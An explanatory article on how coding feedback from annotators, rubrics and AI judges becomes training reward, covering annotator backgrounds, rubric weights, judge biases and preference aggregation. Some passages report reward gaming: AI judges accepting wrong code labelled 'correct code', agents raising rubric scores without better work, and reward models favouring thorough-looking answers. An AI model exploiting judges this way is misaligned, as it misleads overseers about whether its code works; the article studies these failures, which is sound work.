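To train on these labels, the team used a variant of direct preference optimisation that doesn't need pairs. It scores each stretch of the assistant's work with the same ratio of probabilities. Training pushes the score up for stretches that drew a positive reaction and down for those that drew a negative one, relative to a running average of all the scores. The model learns to imitate the neutral stretches. A model trained to imitate all of the same conversations, regardless of the reactions, solved 54.2 per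 cent of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark OpenAI had by then given up, and 14.8 per cent on an internal benchmark. The model trained on the reactions solved 59.8 and 28.1 per cent respectively.

The engineers' reactions therefore contain useful information about whether code works. But in a separate test, simply discarding the stretches of work they disliked lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8 to 37.2 per cent, probably because those stretches still contain a lot of sound code.

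### What each group can notice

The groups differ in experience, but they differ at least as much in how they meet the code.

| Who judges | How they came to judge | Experience | What they see | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Hired by Scale AI | Work experience in software engineering | Two chat answers of about 2,100 characters on average, explanation included | Wang and colleagues |
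| Freelancers | 73 people hired through Prolific | Software background and a computer science degree | Two short Python programs and a note on how they differ | Mokhova and colleagues |
| A research team's developers | 18 people | 95 per cent have programmed for over two years | Two Python programs, for 7.8 minutes on average | Liu and colleagues |
| Site visitors | Unpaid, from over 500 internet addresses, plus 15 volunteer experts | Open to anyone | Two programs they can run and edit | Zhuo and colleagues |
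| Cursor users | Customers of the tool | Any | A suggestion or edit in their own project | Jackson and colleagues |
| Company engineers | Employees doing their normal work | Senior | A whole session on their own task | *The Verification Horizon* |

A contractor who compares the two versions of the mean function can't know whether it will be used in the shop or the greenhouse, but a Cursor user knows, and will find out quickly if the shop's page crashes.

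The greenhouse case is harder because the fault stays hidden until a sensor breaks. If that happens after six months, the model could have gone through more than 800 versions by then, since Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. Even if somebody traces the overheated plants back to the line that returned 0.0, the model will have long since been trained on the accept from six months earlier.

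The complaints in the Qwen data are consistent with this. Among the negative reactions, 56.6 per cent concerned errors in carrying out tasks and 21.1 per cent concerned misunderstood requests, both of which an engineer notices within the session. An experienced engineer may see straight away that a design will be awkward to extend, but the problem may also go unmentioned until someone tries to extend it a year later.

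### Who is missing

None of these groups had to include people who maintain a project for years. Some of NVIDIA's contractors and Alibaba's engineers surely do, but the contractors judged answers to strangers' questions, and nobody was going to maintain the code in those answers. These annotators could guess how easy the code would be to change, but they never found out whether they were right.

Maintainers can still influence training through the history of their projects. Liu and colleagues took 22,469 changes to Python projects and used a Llama model to turn most of them into comparisons in which the later version was labelled as better. The maintainers had presumably decided that each change was worth making. But the Llama model rewrote both versions and supplied the criterion for preferring the later one, so the comparisons mix the original programmer's judgement with the model's account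 of it.

Security and operations staff are also hard to find. In Mokhova and colleagues' survey of 25 engineers, 88 per cent worked in front-end, back-end or full-stack development or in machine learning, so at most three could have been security or operations specialists. General programmers seem to recognise this gap. Liu and colleagues' developers reported very high confidence in 32 per cent of their correctness judgements but only 19 per cent of their security judgements, partly because security is hard to judge without specialist knowledge. Operations staff have to restart failed services, so they would also care whether an error message names the cause, which rarely decides a comparison between two snippets.

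Programming languages are unevenly covered too. In NVIDIA's code data, 38 per cent of the comparisons involve Python and 23 per cent involve JavaScript and related languages for building web pages. Rust accounts for 1.1 per cent, or fewer than 100 comparisons. The 14 languages don't include Swift or Kotlin, which are common in phone apps, or COBOL, which many banks still use. A reward model judging Rust code has to apply what it learned from Python, where error-handling conventions are quite different. The requests came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by April 2023, when people mostly asked for short pieces of code.

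None of NVIDIA's code annotators came from China, Nigeria or Kenya, and only 0.1 per cent came from Germany. Palestine accounted for 4.7 per cent, more than the United Kingdom. It isn't clear that these differences affect which code annotators prefer, since none of these sources tests whether engineers with similar jobs in different countries prefer different programs. The restriction to English has a more obvious effect. Annotators had to skip coding requests that were substantially in another language, so they hardly ever judged whether code comments would suit a team that works in Korean or Portuguese.

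### Whether the annotators' background matters

The best evidence that background affects judgements of code still comes from the readability studies. In Buse and Weimer's study, first-year students ranked the same snippets somewhat differently from older students. That difference is worth taking seriously, but it concerns ratings of short snippets and doesn't show that the more experienced group was right.

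In NVIDIA's data, Scale AI's annotators usually called one answer "better", while those from Translated, a language company that handled the questions in other languages, more often said "slightly better" or ended up with a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give firmer verdicts. They also point out that the two groups judged different questions, and easier questions could produce answers closer in quality. Because the groups never judged the same pairs, the data can't be used to separate the two explanations.

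The reward models that NVIDIA trained on separate parts of the data gave a more surprising result. In both tests below, a reward model chooses between a correct and an incorrect program, so guessing scores about 50 per cent.

| Training data | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, coding |
|---|---|---|
| Code comparisons, by people with software engineering experience | 65.5 | 54.8 |
| Science and mathematics comparisons, by people with relevant degrees | 68.5 | 66.7 |

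The second reward model did better on code, although its training data was only about half as large and contained almost no code, because NVIDIA told the science annotators to skip tasks that required coding. Wang and colleagues think the reason is that code annotators had to consider comments and style, while the tests count only correctness. Results on RM-Bench, which covers chat, mathematics and safety as well as code, support this explanation. In the benchmark's easy pairs, the better answer is also longer or more heavily formatted, and in its hard pairs, the worse answer is. The reward model trained on code comparisons got 94.0 per cent of the easy pairs right, the best score of any that NVIDIA tested, but only 52.2 per cent of the hard ones, little better than chance. It had learned to give higher scores to answers that look thorough.

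The two groups differed in their questions and instructions as well as their backgrounds, and any of these differences could have produced the gap, so it doesn't show that scientists judge code better than programmers. The JudgeBench figures are also unreliable. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 42 pairs, which would make the difference between the reward models five pairs.

None of these studies isolates the effect of annotators' background on a trained model. The Qwen comparison doesn't either, because every version learned from the same senior engineers. A clean test would give the same pairs and instructions to two groups, such as contractors and long-term maintainers, and train a reward model on each group's answers. It would then train one coding model against each reward model and compare the code they write. At 7.8 minutes per judgement and three judges per pair, labelling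 a set the size of NVIDIA's code data would take each group about 3,450 hours, and long-term maintainers already have plenty of other work.

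## How rubrics turn standards into scores

NVIDIA told its annotators to look for comments and an established coding style, but each of them still decided how much those qualities counted against everything else. A rubric puts that decision in writing by giving each criterion a weight. A judge marks the program on each criterion, and the total is a weighted average, as in *Before the Rollout Ends*:

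score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here w is the weight of a criterion and r is the judge's mark on it. For a yes-or-no question, r is 1 or 0.

Take the two versions of the mean function again. Version A only does the arithmetic, while version B checks its input and returns 0.0 for an empty list. A small rubric might look like this:

| Question | Weight | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
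| Does it return 3 for [2, 4]? | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Does it raise an error for an empty list? | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Does it check the type of its input? | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Is it shorter than five lines? | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Version A scores 8/10, or 0.80, and version B scores 6/10, or 0.60. If the weight of the type check is raised from 2 to 5, version A scores 8/13, or 0.62, and version B scores 9/13, or 0.69, so B wins even though the programs and the judge's answers are the same. A team whose functions receive data from outside might well choose 5, and a team that checks its data earlier might choose 2.

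The first question had the largest weight in the original rubric, but it could not affect which program won because both programs pass it. The same thing happens in training. *Before the Rollout Ends* subtracts the average score of a group of attempts from each attempt's score, so a criterion that every attempt meets equally cannot raise one attempt's result above another's. The written weights therefore don't show which criteria decide the reward.

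### What four rubrics contain

In *CodeUltraFeedback*, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5, by then an older OpenAI model, to score 40,000 answers to 10,000 coding requests. They assigned each request one of five qualities: following instructions, explanation, complexity and efficiency, readability, or coding style. The model rated each answer from 1 to 5 on that quality and gave a written reason.

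The readability template mentions comments or documentation at all five levels. Code with minimal comments belongs at level 2, and no higher level covers code clear enough to need none. In a printed example about a search algorithm, one answer got a 2 with the reason "The code is clear, but the comments are minimal". The user had asked for each stage to be illustrated, so that low mark is defensible. But version A of the mean function has no comments, and under this template it would be unlikely to score above 2 for readability.

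A rubric can also weight some qualities more than others without stating any weights. *CODESKILL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to write advice for coding agents, for example on how to diagnose a failed build. A judge scores the advice rather than any code. It answers a list of yes-or-no questions, and the score is the share answered yes. One of the paper's rubrics has 16 questions: three on each of five dimensions, such as whether the advice is specific and whether it rests on what an agent did, and one on format. Each of the five dimensions therefore counts for 18.75 per cent of the score and format for 6.25 per cent.

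This method gives version A of the mean function three yes answers out of four and version B two. Suppose the rubric's author splits the type check into three questions about whether the function checks that it received a list, checks that every item is a number, and catches the division error. Version B then gets four out of six and version A still gets three, so B wins. An author who can think of more questions about defensive checks than about anything else gives those checks more weight, perhaps without noticing.

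Li and colleagues don't rely on the rubric alone, because advice can look plausible and still be useless. Their reward for a piece of advice is

0.25 × rubric score + (how closely the agent followed the advice) × (improvement in the agent's result)

Suppose the advice scores 0.75 on the rubric, with 12 of 16 questions right. A coding agent solves a related task in one of four runs without the advice, then solves it with the advice, an improvement of 0.75. If the judge finds that the agent met six of the eight conditions for following the advice, the reward is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.75. Advice with full marks on the rubric that makes no difference to the agent receives a reward of only 0.25.

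Unlike CodeUltraFeedback, *Before the Rollout Ends* restricts scoring for style. Its instructions forbid separate criteria for comments, formatting, helper functions, repeated code or cleanup, unless the change shows a concrete risk to behaviour, compatibility or maintainability that affects the task. This ban applies to rubrics that help an agent choose among its own partial attempts. The separate instructions for writing training rubrics don't include it.

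The rubrics gave code quality and maintainability only 0.47 per cent of the total weight, according to an analysis of 1,891 criteria for 500 repair tasks. Functional correctness received the largest share, 18 per cent. Whether the agent submitted its patch in a complete and readable format received 9.5 per cent, about twenty times as much as maintainability. Maintainability received so little weight because the rubrics are meant to predict whether the finished work will pass the tests.

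Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, score how an agent works as well as what it produces. Their criteria cover which files and functions the agent should have found relevant, what kind of edit it should have made, whether it avoided pointless repetition, and whether it stayed within a reasonable number of steps. Their reason is that a test-based reward treats an efficient repair and a rambling one alike. If s is the rubric score, between 0 and 1, the reward is

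(1 − γ) × s for a run that fails the tests

γ + (1 − γ) × s for a run that passes them

with γ between 0.5 and 1. If γ is 0.6, a failing run can earn at most 0.4 and a passing run at least 0.6, so no amount of tidy work makes up for failing the tests. Among passing runs, though, the rubric decides. An agent that fixed the bug in a different file from the expected one would lose marks even if that was the better place for the fix.

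The table shows who was behind each rubric.

| Rubric | What it scores | Who wrote the criteria | Who applies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeUltraFeedback (Weyssow and colleagues) | Answers to coding requests | The researchers | GPT-3.5 |
| CODESKILL (Li and colleagues) | Advice for coding agents | The researchers | GPT-5.4-mini |
| *Before the Rollout Ends* | Unfinished repair runs | Language models, following the researchers' instructions | Language models |
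| SWE-TRACE (Han and colleagues) | Finished repair runs | MiniMax 2.5, then a model trained on its rubrics | A reward model trained on test results and a language model's verdicts |

None of these procedures has working developers check the criteria. *Before the Rollout Ends* comes closest to a check by comparing its training rubrics with test results. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote the criteria and the initial weights. The researchers found that it often gave too much weight to secondary behaviour and too little to the main way the task could go wrong. They kept the criteria and searched for weights that better matched the test results. On 3,410 pairs of runs that the search had not used, the rubrics' agreement with the tests rose from 66.4 to 72.9 per cent. The individual runs also appeared in pairs that the search did use, so the gain on new runs may be smaller. Still, the model's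 weights were clearly some way off, even on a question with a checkable answer.

### Marking programs separately or side by side

Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026), in *CriterAlign*, found that breaking a judgement into criteria can make an AI judge less accurate. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model, to predict human votes from BigCodeReward, a test set drawn from the comparison site BigCodeArena. Each vote was a win for the first program, a win for the second or a tie.

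| Method | Agreement with votes on 3,785 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Existing rubric methods, marking each program separately | 48.1 to 55.0% |
| One overall judgement | 60.4% |
| Criteria applied to both programs side by side | 61.8% |
| One overall judgement, with guidance drawn from other votes | 64.4% |
| Full CriterAlign method | 66.3% |

Voters preferred the first program 45 per cent of the time, so a judge that always picked it would have scored 45 per cent. The weakest rubric method scored barely higher.

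A likely reason is that separate marking doesn't record how much better one program is than the other. If both programs display their results clearly enough, both get a yes, even if one display is far better and that decided the vote. The weighted sum was not the only problem, because Li and colleagues also tried giving the separate marks to a final judge, which could weigh them in any way, and no version did better than 55.0 per cent.

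In CriterAlign, a model first writes 16 to 20 criteria for comparing two programs, and a judge decides which program better meets each one. When the judge calls a criterion a tie, the model tries to split it into finer ones. The judge then repeats every comparison with the programs in the opposite order, and the method drops any verdict that changes. A final judge reads the remaining verdicts and picks a winner.

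The guidance accounts for much of the improvement. Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of the votes, showed a model how each person had voted, and asked it to reconstruct the person's reasons. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the guidance by summarising how those reasons differed from the AI judge's. Adding the guidance to the plain judge, with no criteria, raised agreement by 4 points, while adding the side-by-side criteria without the guidance raised it by less than 2. The voters had never written down their reasons, so the guidance is a model's guess at this group's taste.

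Agreement of 66.3 per cent therefore means that the method predicts these visitors' votes somewhat better than a plain judge. It doesn't mean that the chosen programs are more often correct or easier to maintain. The instructions for writing criteria put readability, comments and maintainability last, and allow them only where they are likely to affect the user's preference. That makes sense for predicting votes, but if the score became a training reward, a coding model would get little credit for maintainability whenever voters tended to overlook it.

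A judge can also reach the right answer for poor reasons. In the paper's case study, the request is for a program that displays Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell in a row lives or dies depending on its own state and those of its two neighbours, which gives eight cases. In the printed code, program A gets three of the eight cases wrong, while program B gets them all right. Starting from one live cell, program A prints a single mark that moves one place to the right on each line, instead of the spreading triangle that Rule 30 should produce.

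The plain judge picked program A because it was simpler. CriterAlign picked B, the better program, but the paper attributes the choice to B's coloured output, edge handling and fixed width. None of the five printed criteria covers whether the eight cases are correct. B gets credit under one of them, with high confidence, for letting the user change the number of lines while the program runs. Li and colleagues point out that neither program can do this.

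### What sways an AI judge

Even a well-written criterion depends on the judge reading the code properly. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested this with changes that leave a program's behaviour exactly as it was. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each, and removed all the comments. They then asked AI judges whether each solution was correct, before and after each change. These are the results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on Python:

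| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| A comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| A comment saying that an expert wrote it | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| A comment saying that a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Variable names replaced with random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 17.5% |
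| An extra function that the program never uses | 77.7% | 32.8% |

The last column is the false positive rate, the share of wrong programs that the judge accepts as correct. A two-word comment raised it by 12 points, while the claim of expertise had little effect. The two-word comment also made GPT-4o accept more correct programs, so the judge would have looked better in a test that used only correct programs.

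Variable names made of random letters make code harder to read, yet they made the judge more lenient. Moon and colleagues found that this leniency grew with the length of the names. Unused code had no consistent effect, making GPT-4o less likely to accept Python programs but Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, more likely to accept them. Asking the judges to write test cases before deciding did not remove the biases.

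Much stronger judges have appeared since, so these rates are out of date. But the problem matters more in training than in a one-off evaluation, because a coding model that gets a higher reward for writing "correct code" above its programs will learn to do so.

Newer studies confirm that the order in which programs are shown also affects AI judges. In CriterAlign, before filtering, the first program won 44.4 per cent of the verdicts on individual criteria and the second won 31.5 per cent. Li and colleagues report that about 34 per cent of the verdicts changed when the order was reversed, although the share calculated from their counts before and after filtering is about 26 per cent.

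Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, compared 13 AI judges with the choices of people using coding tools. The best judge in each setting matched 68 per cent of choices when people were completing code in an editor, 56 per cent when they asked for an edit to a highlighted passage, and 67 per cent when they asked for code in a chat. Guessing would match 50 per cent. These figures leave out cases in which a judge changed its pick when the two options were swapped. Counting those cases as errors lowers Claude Sonnet 4's result on completions from 68 to 56 per cent. It lowers the chat result of Atla Selene 1 Mini, a small model built for judging, from 64 to 19 per cent.

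People did not match the users' choices perfectly either. On 30 examples of each kind, the annotators' majority choice matched the original user's on 83 per cent of completions, 67 per cent of edits and 70 per cent of chat answers. These percentages are rough because the samples are small, but they suggest that even the best judge of edits or chat answers could not get close to 100 per cent.

To find out which qualities the judges and users favoured, Mittal and colleagues had a model mark how each pair differed on a list of them. They then fitted one statistical model to the users' choices and one to each judge's. In chat, the judges favoured longer explanations and the users shorter ones. In completions, the judges gave more weight than the users to whether the code worked and less to whether it was clear. AI judges don't always seem to favour comments. In one printed example of an edit,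 the user picked the version with more comments and less error handling, and the judge picked the other one.

Mittal and colleagues describe the judges as overvaluing working code, which assumes that the users' choices are the right standard. Although that assumption is more reasonable for clarity, it is doubtful for correctness, because a user may pick a clear completion without noticing that it doesn't work. A judge that disagrees with that choice is right.

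### Open to dispute, but easy to tick

The main argument for rubrics is that people can read them and object. Anyone who thinks good code needs few comments can point to the lines in the CodeUltraFeedback template that call for more. NVIDIA's reward model had also learned to favour thorough-looking answers, but Wang and colleagues could discover this only by testing the finished model. A developer can argue that 0.47 per cent is too little weight for maintainability, but pairwise comparisons contain no such figure.

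The criteria may go largely unread in practice. When a language model writes new ones for every task, 500 tasks produce nearly 2,000 criteria, and a large training run would involve many more. Developers could instead review the instructions for writing rubrics, which are only a few pages long. But small differences between two sets of instructions are easy to overlook, such as the missing ban on style criteria in the training prompt of *Before the Rollout Ends*.

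The main objection to rubrics is that they reward whatever is easiest to check. A judge can easily see that a function has an exception handler or that a change includes tests, but it is much harder to decide whether the handler does the right thing or whether the tests would catch a real mistake. Version B of the mean function meets a criterion such as "handles empty input" even in the greenhouse, where returning 0.0 does harm.

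*Before the Rollout Ends* shows how scores can rise without the work getting better. The researchers followed 500 repair runs and had a judge score each one every ten steps. The average score rose from 0.43 after ten steps to 0.85 after a hundred, although the proportion of runs that would eventually succeed had not changed. By step 100 the agents had done more of the things on the rubric, such as editing and testing. The scores also became less accurate as predictions of success, and the researchers concluded that they should only compare runs at the same step.

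Better questions would answer part of the objection. One criterion in the same paper concerns a fault in Django, a popular web framework, which sometimes clears old entries from a cache. When the database query returns nothing to clear, the code must finish without reading from the missing result or deleting a valid entry. Simply having a handler for that case is not enough. A similar question for the greenhouse would be "Does the control program treat an empty list differently from a temperature of zero?", and for the shop, "Does a product with no ratings still get a page?" Version A passes only the greenhouse question, and version B passes only the shop question.

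Whoever writes questions like these has to know what the function is for and decide how much each question matters. For correctness, tests can help with that decision. *Before the Rollout Ends* could improve its weights because it already had a test result for every run. Nobody has a comparable result for maintainability when the rubric is written.

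## What pairwise comparisons do with disagreement

Suppose 100 annotators compare two versions of a function, one with defensive checks and one without, and 60 of them pick the version with checks. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores that best fit this vote differ by

ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

The reward model learns only the 0.41 gap from the vote. That gap is the same whether all 100 annotators are close to indifferent, each picking the checks six times out of ten, or 60 of them always want checks and 40 never do.

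### How a narrow majority becomes a habit

A model trained on this vote won't necessarily write checks 60 per cent of the time. That depends on β, the weight of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Mathematically, the trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact best solution:

new probability of a program ∝ starting probability × exp(r/β)

where r is the program's score. With only two styles to choose from, this becomes

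new odds = starting odds × (odds in the vote)^(1/β)

The odds in the vote are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. If β is 0.1 and the starting model writes both styles equally often, the odds after training are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model writes checks about 98 per cent of the time.

| β | Share with checks, if the starting model writes them 50% of the time | Share with checks, if the starting model writes them 10% of the time |
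|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

The model reproduces the vote only in the top left cell. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point more generally, that the trained model matches people's preferences only if β is 1 and the starting model is not already biased toward any option. With no penalty, a 51 to 49 vote is enough to make the model always pick the majority's choice.

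These figures assume that the reward model captures the vote exactly, that there are only two styles, and that training reaches the best solution. In practice, training often stops early, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the usual algorithms only approximate this objective. Xiao and colleagues add that reward models tend to overfit their comparisons, in which case β may partly correct the scores instead of distorting them. The 98 per cent is therefore better read as a sign of which way training pushes the model than as a forecast.

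Strong amplification is useful when one answer is right. The same formula applies to test-based rewards. If passing the tests earns 1 and failing earns 0, a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a passing program by about 22,000. Amplification becomes a problem when it is applied in the same way to a 60/40 split over style.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety, so that the best solution matches the vote. On two small, older models, this reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model by 29 and 41 per cent. But programmers may not want a model that matches the vote either. If it added checks to a random 60 per cent of functions, the codebase would have no consistent convention, which would probably annoy both the people who prefer the checks and the people who don't.

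### Reasons that the data doesn't record

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a judgement but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. The use an annotator pictures for the code is one example, and the annotator's identity and instructions can be others. Mokhova and colleagues noticed hidden context in judgements of code. When comparing programs for complexity, GPT-5-mini sometimes favoured the one that was faster on average, while experts may go by the worst case.

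Take a function that reads an amount of money from a file. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators picture a throwaway script and 40 per cent picture a payment service, and that they value the two versions as follows, out of 10:

| Version | Value in a throwaway script | Value in a payment service | Average over annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| With checks | 9 | 10 | 9.4 |

The plain version wins 60 per cent of the votes, although the checks barely inconvenience the first group and matter enormously to the second. With a β of 0.1 and even starting odds, the model would write the plain version 98 per cent of the time, including for payment services if the user doesn't say what the code is for. The comparisons record which version each person preferred but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use such data, however much there is,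 to rank options correctly by their average value to people. They also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The scores instead follow a voting rule called Borda count. A program's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other programs. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks programs by Borda count, assuming unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any program any score.

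Borda count can give odd results when there are more than two programs. For example, the comparison could also include an overbuilt version of the function that checks everything twice and logs every step. Everyone would think it was worse than the version with checks, but the payment group would still prefer it to the plain one.

| Version | Wins against plain | Wins against checks | Wins against overbuilt | Borda count |
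|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| With checks | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Overbuilt | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The version with checks now ranks first, although the annotators' preferences have not changed and 60 per cent still prefer the plain version. The best-fitting scores predict that 58 per cent of annotators prefer the version with checks to the plain one, when only 40 per cent do. The ranking therefore depends partly on which other programs the coding model happened to generate for comparison.

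The rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the script group claimed to prefer the overbuilt version to the one with checks, the Borda count of the version with checks would fall to 40 per cent and the plain version would win. A contractor paid per comparison has little reason to do this, but a company might do it to make a shared tool suit its own code.

Some disagreement is harmless. If each judgement is a shared opinion plus random noise, and the noise has the same spread for every program, the scores put the programs in the right order. Simple inconsistency could be noise of this kind. The payment example doesn't fit this pattern because the two groups nearly agree about the checks but disagree widely about the plain version.

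Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average satisfaction can be lost when one reward model represents many people. In their setting, each user gives every answer a value between 0 and 1, and picks the better of two answers more reliably when their values are further apart. If users pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3 per cent of the time, and each user makes only one comparison, then for some populations no method can achieve more than about 40 per cent of the best possible average. Standard RLHF can do far worse when it also has to stay close to a starting model. These are worst cases, and may look nothing like a real group of annotators.

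Nash learning from human feedback, the method that achieves the best guarantee, looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head votes. Without a limit on drift, it would choose the plain version in the example above whether or not the overbuilt one was included. That removes the oddity, but the payment service would still get code without checks.

### When looks outweigh correctness

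A single score also adds together qualities that a developer would want to keep apart. Suppose tidy looks add 1.0 to a program's score, while correctness adds only 0.5 because annotators seldom notice bugs. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. A tidy wrong program then scores 1.0 and a plain correct one scores 0.5, so the predicted chance that the wrong one wins is

1/(1 + exp(−0.5)) ≈ 62%

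With a β of 0.1 and even starting odds, the trained model would write the tidy but wrong program about 99 per cent of the time.

Annotators can produce this result even if they care most about correctness. Suppose they always reject a program when they spot a bug in it, and otherwise pick the tidier program 73 per cent of the time, which is what a gap of 1.0 implies. If they spot the bug in 15 per cent of comparisons, the tidier but incorrect program wins 0.85 × 0.73, or 62 per cent, of the time. They would have to spot the bug in about 32 per cent of comparisons for the correct program to win half the time.

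Hiring more annotators doesn't solve this. It only gives a more precise estimate of the 62 per cent who pick the wrong program. Taking a majority vote makes the problem worse, because a majority of five independent annotators would pick the wrong program about 72 per cent of the time.

### Divided votes and weak preferences

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual votes in two collections of chatbot comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, to find out why annotators disagree. Annotators clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The HelpSteer2 figure includes the pairs with the most disagreement, which the published version of the dataset had left out.

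Three of the researchers then labelled the causes in 50 divided pairs from each collection. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The requests were general, so the percentages may not carry over to code. The causes of disagreement probably do. Disagreements about length and detail resemble the dispute over comments, and an open-ended request leaves annotators to imagine for themselves whether the code is for the payment service or the script. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects personal preference rather than carelessness.

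Standard reward models lose information about how much annotators disagree. Developers commonly train on the majority's choice, so a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same training label. Training on every vote separately keeps the split in the data, but the model still gives each answer only one score. A small gap between two answers' scores can mean either that people are divided or that they all find the answers about equally good.

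Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between the scores of two responses signals a divided vote. Given one divided pair and one pair on which people agreed, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes gave the divided pair the smaller gap only 46 per cent of the time on MultiPref and 48 per cent on HelpSteer2, where guessing would get 50 per cent. A model trained on all the votes did no better. An AI judge had a similar problem, declaring a winner in 74 per cent of the divided MultiPref pairs and 73 per cent of the agreed ones.

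### Predicting a spread of scores

One response is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each program instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues have it predict an average and a variance. A program that all the annotators find mediocre gets a middling average and a small variance, while one that half of them love and half hate gets a similar average and a large variance.

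Zhang and colleagues' version of this method identified the divided pair 62 per cent of the time on MultiPref and 58 per cent on HelpSteer2, and it predicted which answer people preferred as well as the standard model did. This is a modest improvement, and the method requires several judgements of each pair, which makes the data more expensive.

Developers still have to decide what to do about a large variance. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest cautiously choosing the answer whose score is highest at the low end of its range. This works well in the payment example, where the version with checks is worth at least 9 to everybody. In a project whose maintainers dislike redundant checks, the version with checks would be the wrong choice every time. The variance shows that people disagree, but not which side the current user is on. Both teams tested their methods on chatbot data, so how well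 the methods work for code is an open question.

### Naming the criterion

Researchers have also tried telling reward models for code which criterion to judge by. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained reward models on more than 350,000 code comparisons covering correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability combined. Most training examples came with an instruction naming one of these criteria, so the same program can get a high score for speed and a low one for readability.

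Their largest model picked the better program in 87.6 per cent of the readability and maintainability pairs in their benchmark, compared with 75.5 per cent for Athene-RM-70B, an existing general-purpose reward model. The larger AceCoder reward model, trained on comparisons built from test results, scored 46.4 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Training on test results evidently did not enable it to predict which code maintainers prefer.

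The instructions seem to account for only a small part of the improvement over earlier models, so most of it probably comes from the data. A mid-sized Themis model trained without named criteria averaged 87.88 per cent across the benchmark. Listing all five criteria at once raised this to 88.16 per cent, and the full method, with a specific criterion for each comparison, reached 89.78 per cent.

Much of that data consists of changes to open-source projects, with the later version labelled as better. Paul and colleagues trained on changes from before March 2019. In practice, "maintainable" means whatever those projects' developers considered an improvement at the time, as selected and filtered by language models. Naming the criterion keeps a preference about speed from being mistaken for one about readability, but it doesn't settle what readable code looks like. Mokhova and colleagues' annotators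 disagreed about comments even when they knew they were judging comments.

A criterion's definition can also favor one side of a disagreement. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) distinguishes preferences with a verifiable best answer, such as correctness and security, from those without one, such as conciseness. The distinction is sensible, but the study also assumes that people prefer concise code. On that assumption, the plain version of the payment function beats the one with checks, regardless of what the function is for.

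### Letting each project state its own standard

The remaining option is to let the people who will use the code say what they want. *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that developers would like to control settings such as whether to write unit tests by default, whether to add comments only on request, and whether to put readability ahead of performance. Many projects already write such rules down in an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, which a coding agent reads before it starts work. More than 60,000 public repositories have one, according to figures cited in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026).

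Agents generally follow these files. Gloaguen and colleagues ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, the agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. They also ran more tests. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 per cent on average, which could easily be chance, and increased costs by up to 19 per cent.

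*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result from 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks. Context files made no measurable difference to correctness, and an effect larger than 10 to 15 percentage points was unlikely. When the agents failed, it was mostly because they designed or connected the code badly, not because they lacked information about the project.

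This is weak evidence against instruction files as a remedy for disagreement, since both studies measured whether the code passed tests. An instruction like "no comments unless asked" should have no effect on that. Neither study measured whether a project's maintainers liked the code better or had to change less of it, which would be more relevant. Gloaguen and colleagues do recommend the files for conventions that an agent wouldn't otherwise know about.

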